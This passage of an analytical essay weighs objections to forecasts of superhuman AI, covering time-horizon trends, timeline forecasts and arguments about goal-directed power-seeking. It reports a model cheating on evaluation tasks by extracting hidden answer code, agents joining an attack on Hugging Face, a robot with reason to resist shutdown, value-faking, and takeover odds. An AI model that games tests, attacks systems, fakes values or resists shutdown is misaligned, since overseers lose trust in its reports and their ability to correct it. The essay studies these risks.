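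5. The system would therefore have no insurmountable advantage.

They call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a computer program, and long-term if nobody can judge the plan with confidence before carrying it out.

A simple model of a chaotic system supports step 2. If small errors in a forecast keep doubling, then:

extra time the forecast stays useful = doubling time × log₂(gain in initial accuracy)

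If errors double every month, measurements that are 1,000 times more accurate extend the forecast by about ten months, and another thousandfold gain adds ten more. But if errors double every year, the same gain adds about ten years, which would be a large advantage in business. The argument depends on how fast errors grow in a given field, and Barak and Edelman do not measure this for companies or politics.

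Chess is almost ideal for planning. Both players see the whole position, the rules never change, and a program can try different lines of play from the same position. It may sacrifice its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply. A chief executive does not know what rivals will launch or which laws will pass, and cannot repeat a year to test a different strategy. A plan thirty moves deep loses most of its value if something unforeseen upsets it at the third. Barak and Edelman also doubt that boards would trust an AI chief executive whose strategy nobody could explain. They think an AI adviser is more plausible, because it could justify each recommendation by its effect on something measurable, such as market share.

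They support this with the results of cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to men at entry. These are some of the averages, with the men's later earnings:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chiefs of companies with 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chiefs of companies with 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chiefs of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
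| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives would score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. The data suggest that other qualities matter more. But chief executives of larger companies score higher than those of smaller ones, so the ability that the tests measure may still help. Chief executives also differ in charm, ambition and luck. A system that matched a good chief executive in everything else, and could also read every contract and email in the company, would have an advantage that none of the Swedish recruits in the data had.

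Chess also gives a reason to doubt step 4. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. Engines have since improved so much that, as Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote, the person would presumably add nothing to the team. People with AI advisers might likewise keep up with AIs acting alone for some years, but after that add little and slow things down.

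Competition also weakens step 2. Grace notes that winning a contest depends on being better than the opponent, so extra skill can keep helping. A chief executive who can see two months further ahead than a rival might win the market even if neither can see beyond a year. A power-seeking system could also gain advantages one at a time, through hacking or research, and revise its plans after each, so it would not need one intricate plan. This route is hard for Barak and Edelman to dismiss because they expect AI to surpass people at hacking and at much of scientific discovery.

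### Using AI before anyone else adopts it

Slow adoption would not hold back a laboratory that uses its own systems first, because it can put a new model to work on AI research without waiting for customers. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic happened while most American firms were not using AI.

Narayanan partly answers this by arguing that adoption also limits innovation, because models have finished learning from the internet and now have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. A laboratory without access to hospitals might therefore struggle to build a superhuman doctor. This argument is weaker for programming, hacking and AI research, because a laboratory can practise these itself.

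Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But according to METR, during an evaluation in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Users have to change their habits before they benefit from AI, but an intruder doesn't need anyone's cooperation. The attack also makes it harder to believe that AI is easy to control, although one break-in falls far short of lasting power.

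The two researchers do take such dangers seriously. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they answered a critic who accepts that the economic data fit a normal technology but thinks cyber and biological risks justify restricting what companies release. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and adapting to harm. Resilience would help against many attackers, human or artificial. Whether it would be enough depends on how fast AI's ability to attack grows compared with society's ability to prepare, so the growth rates in earlier sections matter here.

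### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where machines can do much better than people because people's ability to calculate is limited. Narayanan's slides suggest that the task itself limits performance in writing, while missing knowledge limits it in medical research. On this basis, he and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

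Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best possible performance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they mean trained teams with good data and simple software, not unaided brains. They believe such teams already get almost everything out of the available information. Neither argument shows how much room for improvement these teams leave.

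*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is strong, direct evidence against the idea that people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be. Barak and Edelman had also doubted that AI would be much better at manipulating people, comparing the task to talking a dog out of a bone.

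The prediction about self-interest may still hold, because a donor can be glad to have given. A donation is also a much smaller request than handing over a company or an army. According to the newsletter, the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened by September 2025. But the earlier argument about checkpoints relies on people refusing to give AI systems more control, which is less reassuring if those systems are better than professionals at changing people's minds.

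### Doubts about dangerous goals

A system might be able to take power and still have no reason to do so. Grace questions whether superhuman systems would be goal-directed in the dangerous sense. The clearest danger is a utility maximiser, which always chooses whatever it expects to lead to the best outcome on a fixed ranking. Such a system has a reason to seize almost anything that could help it. But perfect maximisation requires too much calculation for any physical system, so real systems fall somewhere on a spectrum, with a thermostat near one end and a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit near the other.

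Grace thinks many useful systems could stay well short of the mining empire. They might tidy a house or run a social media account reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it. Customers might prefer them, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who help the company succeed in unexpected ways.

The best reply is that a system can be dangerous without being a perfect maximiser. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* quotes a version of the risk argument that assumes only three things about a system: it outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy; it makes and carries out plans; and it understands reasonably well what gaining power would allow it to do. Developers have strong commercial reasons to build such systems, because a planner that understands the world is more useful than one that doesn't. Grace's safer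 systems may therefore face strong competition, but it doesn't follow that the planners would have bad aims.

Barak and Edelman also argue that systems trained on short tasks will not normally develop long-term schemes. A language model could make its later predictions very accurate by writing "blah" over and over, because after about ten repetitions the next one is easy to predict. GPT-3 did not do this. Its training scored each prediction separately, so it never learned to accept a few bad scores in exchange for better ones later. The example suits pretraining, but developers now also use reinforcement learning on long tasks and often reward only the final result. That teaches a model to accept early losses within a task, though not necessarily to plan beyond it.

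Grace also doubts that small errors in a system's values would be catastrophic. People's values differ, and most people would not consider a future shaped by someone else's values as bad as extinction. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because a system that shared every human value except variety might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that machine learning systems rarely make this kind of mistake. Programs trained on many photographs almost never produce a face without a nose, though a child drawing from memory might.

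However, a program that generates faces only has to produce typical ones. A planner searches for the option that scores highest by the values it has learned, and the highest score may come from a case where those values are wrong. This resembles Bengio's point about loopholes. Grace concedes that a system might also learn to imitate the values its trainers want while having quite different ones, in which case more examples would not help. Despite the gaps she finds in the argument, she considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

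Yann LeCun's objection is broader. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. People have that drive because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. AI systems have no such history, so they would not develop the drive simply by becoming more intelligent.

The best reply is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which does not depend on any wish to dominate. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. Designers could add other goals and safeguards, as LeCun expects, but they would have to get those right.

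Grace answers that power may be useful for almost any goal and still not be worth the effort of getting it. She would like to find romance, for instance, but does not think taking over the universe is the best way to do so. An AI system might reason differently if it could take control much more easily than a person could. LeCun's objection therefore depends partly on the others in this section. Most goals give a system little reason to seek control if superhuman ability brings power only slowly and against resistance, but a system that could gain power easily could have such a reason without any drive to dominate.

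## How the objections compare with forecasts

Slow adoption and human resistance protect people more if superhuman AI is decades away than if it is a year or two away. Most forecasters who name a year extend one of two trends, METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and many then allow for AI speeding up its own development. A critic can often express an objection by changing a number in such a forecast, then see how far the date moves.

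### Two trends behind most dates

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation works it out in three steps:

1. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed.
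2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

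Horizons doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024, according to the September 2026 paper led by Alan Chan of GovAI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over a year, horizons grow 3.3-fold if they double every seven months, 8-fold if every four months, and 16-fold if every three months.

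When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the estimate could be 20 hours or 200, depending on its results on a handful of tasks. In November METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

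The ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, does not involve timing people. Epoch AI explains the statistics behind such an index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), where it builds one for mathematics. A model's chance of answering a question correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Because Epoch AI estimates all of these together, it can compare models that took different tests, and the scale doesn't end when models master one benchmark. The unit is arbitrary, however. Epoch AI set the mathematics scale to match the ECI by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

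Naam quotes Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. If horizons double every four months, the ECI should rise about 15 points a year. Anthropic's version of the index had been rising 15.5 points a year before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The two trends agree, but they aren't independent evidence because both draw heavily on programming.

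Epoch AI also tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to older results and checked how well each predicted later models' results. For the ECI, time horizons (on a log scale) and mathematics, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the models before them. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the data up to April 2026 could not show whether the pace had increased once or was still increasing.

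Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML. In that test, a model has five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not trained for such conditions. The acceleration may therefore be limited to certain kinds of tasks, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier scores for comparison.

### Whether horizons measure real work

METR itself gives most of the reasons for doubt. Its tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The people it times know as little about the project as a new employee would, so an insider might need much less time for the same work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and much worse when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

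METR's November update includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Scores are also low on GDPx, the research firm SemiAnalysis's test of long, realistic jobs in 11 fields. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores, and the start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so they benefit when models seem to need more of it. Even so, someone who had read only METR's chart would probably have expected higher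 scores.

The largest gap comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. Naam reports that in the first seven months of 2026 the company's agents reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. He uses the ECI rule of thumb to estimate an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ. METR's newcomers are also slower than OpenAI's researchers, which would explain some of the gap but probably not a factor of 16.

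Cheating makes a model's horizon even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR concluded that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 20. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the tester discards those attempts. Counting cheating as failure seems right for measuring useful work, but it may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have been able to solve those tasks honestly.

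### From 50% to 80% success

Few people would hand important work to an agent that fails half the time. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon by an amount that depends on why agents fail.

In the simplest model, an agent has the same chance of ruining the task in every minute of it. If H is the 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/H). Setting this to 80% gives:

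t = H × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32H

The measured ratios are lower. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts, gives METR's early results for two models. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. For o3 the figures were 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Naam cites an 80% horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, the ratio was 0.19 or less.

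METR's repeated runs suggest why the simple model, with its constant chance of failure per minute, fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under the simple model, it should succeed about half the time at every task of about two hours. All six attempts at a task would succeed only 1.6% of the time (0.5^6), and all six would fail equally rarely. Most failures therefore come from something in the particular task that the agent can't do, not from bad luck that builds up over time.

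This counts against LeCun's formula, in which every step carries the same risk of error. But it doesn't support the view that repeated attempts will make agents reliable, because trying again doesn't help with a task the agent always fails. A long research project is likely to include some tasks of that kind.

A ratio of 0.18 is about 2.5 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about ten months. That is a modest delay for anyone who thinks 80% is good enough. The difference is much greater at 99%, where extending GPT-5's curve gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to be similar, but has not measured it.

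### The latest forecasts

The best-known dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It uses three milestones:

- **Automated Coder.** The leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI.
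- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI systems are better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is essentially superhuman AI.

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. They used several methods:

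| What the method extends | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement, rising in a straight line at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| The research gain from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

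The agreement between the dates is less impressive than it seems, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic, and METR's report changed the group's minds more than any other source did. If the true speed-up is at the low end of METR's range, several of the dates should all be later.

The February 2027 date deserves the least confidence. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Before the report, even Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The group then kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had happened. That is the right procedure if the model is sound and something unlikely happened. But a result this improbable under the model may well mean that the model is wrong, and the remaining runs would then share its errors.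 The group is looking for the fault and calls its results so far preliminary.

Other people who worry about AI are less certain about 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR that year somewhat below 50%, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster gains within a year or two (Christiano 2026, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

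These forecasters belong to a small community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in this community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

### The September 2026 paper and its four brakes

Chan, Hinton and their co-authors tentatively give mid-2028 as their most specific date, writing that some extrapolations suggest AI will by then automate research projects that last months.

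They don't state a success rate, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose the 80% horizon was three hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. By June 2028, doubling every three months would bring it to about seven working months, doubling every four months to about seven working weeks, and doubling every seven months to one working week.

The paper is more useful for its account of what could prevent an intelligence explosion. GovAI's Chan and his co-authors concede four brakes:

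- **Diminishing returns.** They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, the returns to research, from three areas of AI. In two of the three, the 90% range extends below 1.
- **Compute and data.** They call the evidence on compute mixed, and expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** Theory suggests that fast enough automation could overcome these, but nobody has good data on which tasks they are.
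- **Slow processes.** A training run can take three months or more, and they have no direct evidence on how much this would limit progress.

They also accept that AI's help had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. They write that systems might become superhuman in narrow fields long before they become superhuman in general, and that even general superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. This grants part of the impact objection as well as the growth objections. They argue only that the possibility of an explosion is serious enough to prepare for, not that it will happen.

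Their results depend heavily on what slows progress. If r stays at the estimated values after full automation and nothing else slows progress, they calculate that the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01 in the research equation, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months.

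Now suppose research also needs compute for experiments, the stock of chips is fixed, and compute has a weight of two thirds, as in the earlier section on bottlenecks. The effective λ falls to 0.47, and each doubling takes 1.46 times as long as the one before. The same nine doublings would take about 23 years. Both calculations leave out any jump in research effort when AI takes over, and better software may allow more experiments on the same chips. But the two calculations differ only in how they treat compute, and the evidence on that question is mixed, according to the paper.

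### How far each objection moves the date

| Objection | Forecast assumption it attacks | A sceptic's value | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do much worse on real work (present-weakness) | An 80% horizon of about 4 hours carries over to research | About 15 minutes | 12 to 16 months later, if horizons double every 3 to 4 months |
| Models cannot acquire judgement or learn on the job (method-limit) | AI's research judgement keeps rising at its recent pace | It levels off below the best researchers | No date until someone finds a better method |
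| Chips, money or gains from reinforcement learning run short (growth) | Horizons keep doubling every 3 to 4 months | Every 7 months, as before 2024 | 80% success on month-long tasks in late 2029, not between late 2027 and early 2028 |
| Returns diminish and experiments need compute (growth) | r is 1.2 to 1.9, with no other bottleneck | Effective returns are a third as large | Nine doublings of software efficiency take 23 years, not 17 months |
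| AI contributes little to the speed of research (growth) | AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast | About 1.2 times | Lifland's median for SAR was about 2030 before METR's report, and is now 2027 |
| Ability does not quickly bring power (impact) | Superhuman AI soon changes or dominates the world | Decades of adaptation | Same date for superhuman AI, later effects |

Lifland's change of date comes from the forecasters themselves, while the other delays are calculated from the figures above. His earlier median also reflected more than one assumption, so the difference of about three years is only a rough estimate of this objection's effect.

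Agents' weakness on real work is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because a 16-fold gap is four doublings, which a fast trend closes in 12 to 16 months. The delay becomes serious only if agents also improve more slowly on real work. Starting from 15 minutes in July 2026, they would reach month-long tasks in late 2029 if their horizon doubled every four months, but not until early 2032 if it doubled every seven. The claim in Naam's November essay that the gap is widening therefore matters much more than his claim that it is large.

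In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster tried different doubling times in the AI Futures Project's model. SAR arrived around February 2027 if horizons doubled every month and around August 2027 if they doubled every two months, so adding one month to the doubling time delayed SAR by about half a year.

Better data may not settle the disagreement. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, people who expect acceleration and people who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so both groups can often fit the same new result into their views. Each side could partly address this by naming a value in advance for a measure in the table. For example, if the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks were still under an hour at the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against an SAR that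 year.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times:

| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
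| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates, with a 50% chance of SAR before 2029 in Kokotajlo's forecast |
| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 |

The rows concern different milestones, so they don't form a single series. People often misremember the first forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, not the year by which they gave it an even chance. A year can be the most likely one for an event even if the forecaster thinks the event will probably happen later.

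AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast dates later, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before full automation. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) began to reverse that change. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were also trying to rely less on time horizons, because it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but dates that move by years within a few months are a poor basis for confidence in any particular year.

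For a while, the original scenario predicted longer horizons than had been measured. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's posts noted that one of its curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, and doubted that any model would come close within the year. According to Naam, the scenario predicted about 11 hours for July 2026. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, while the ECI rule of thumb gives about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. By that estimate the scenario was only two months early, but nobody has confirmed the 11-hour figure for Astra on METR's tasks.

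More cautious forecasters also made mistakes. After GPT-5 came out, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that AI was four years away from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability, assuming that the length of task it could complete doubled every 170 days. That length rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 to three hours for Claude Mythos Preview eight months later, which means it doubled about every 85 days. METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, so some of that rise may not be real. METR (2026) found that the new set generally gave results within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide.

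According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam's September essay claimed that there was no sign yet of AI progress speeding up. Epoch AI had already found an acceleration in April, and METR found another at Anthropic a few weeks after the essay. Naam's claim was too broad, though he could fairly answer that most of the progress METR measured was on tidy tasks.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how easily a single result can produce an alarming date. Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's index than Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. The essay converts this gain into 2.86 doublings, which would raise a 12-hour horizon to 87 hours. At five points per doubling, the same gain would raise it to only 36 hours. If horizons then doubled every month, by the end of 2026 AI could do tasks that take a person more than five working years. The essay presents this scenario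 as unlikely and treats the jump as a probable outlier. Anthropic's next public model, Opus 4.7, did return to the old trend. The essay was right to be cautious about the jump, though METR's later data from unreleased models suggest that Anthropic's pace had changed.

Over the past year, the fastest forecasts often predicted advances too early, while several forecasts of slower progress on well-defined tasks predicted them too late. These results provide little evidence about Toby Ord's expectation of a slowdown from 2027, which nobody can test yet.

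### Would steady progress be enough?

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts that the debate matters much. He points out that within three years AI went from struggling to add numbers to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, yet nobody calls this an explosion. He argues that at the present steady rate, AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. If he is right, refuting premise 2 (runaway progress) would not remove most of the danger.

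The AI Futures Project's results partly support him. Its simplest method assumes that progress does not accelerate further, and still puts SAR in July or September 2027. The full model, which includes further acceleration, puts it in February 2027. If these dates are even roughly right, runaway acceleration affects what happens after SAR much more than when SAR arrives.

But Smith draws a conclusion about most fields from trends that mainly cover mathematics and programming. Steady progress on the ECI is compatible with scores of zero in law and with AI-designed tests that METR's staff found useless. He must also assume that ability will spread from work a computer can check to work it can't. That has happened to some extent, but the evidence so far isn't enough to tell how fast it will continue.

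Steady progress also has a cost. It has depended on rapidly growing spending on chips, which probably cannot continue far beyond 2030. Without a software runaway to replace that growth, the steady trend should slow, so it matters how far AI gets first. These are the 80% horizons that different assumptions imply for the end of 2029, in working time:

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
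|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks: 3 hours in April 2026 | 3 years | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI's research tasks: 15 minutes in July 2026 | 8 weeks | 2 days |

In the top left cell, Smith is right, at least for software, and an explosion would hardly affect whether AI surpasses people. In the bottom right cell, AI would be a very good assistant when the money ran short, and superhuman AI might then take decades or require a new method. The other two cells are harder to interpret, because a system that can do six or eight weeks of research on its own might be enough to keep progress going without more chips. Smith's point is therefore strong against critics who accept the recent trend and reject only an explosion, but weak against those who also expect the trend to slow or remain narrow.

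Smith also understates how much the debate matters for policy, since by his own argument, whether slowing AI down is worth trying depends on whether an explosion is possible. He argues that slowing down would be nearly useless against an explosion, because halving the pace might only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. But he allows that if progress is steady, slowing down might give research on controlling AI time to catch up.
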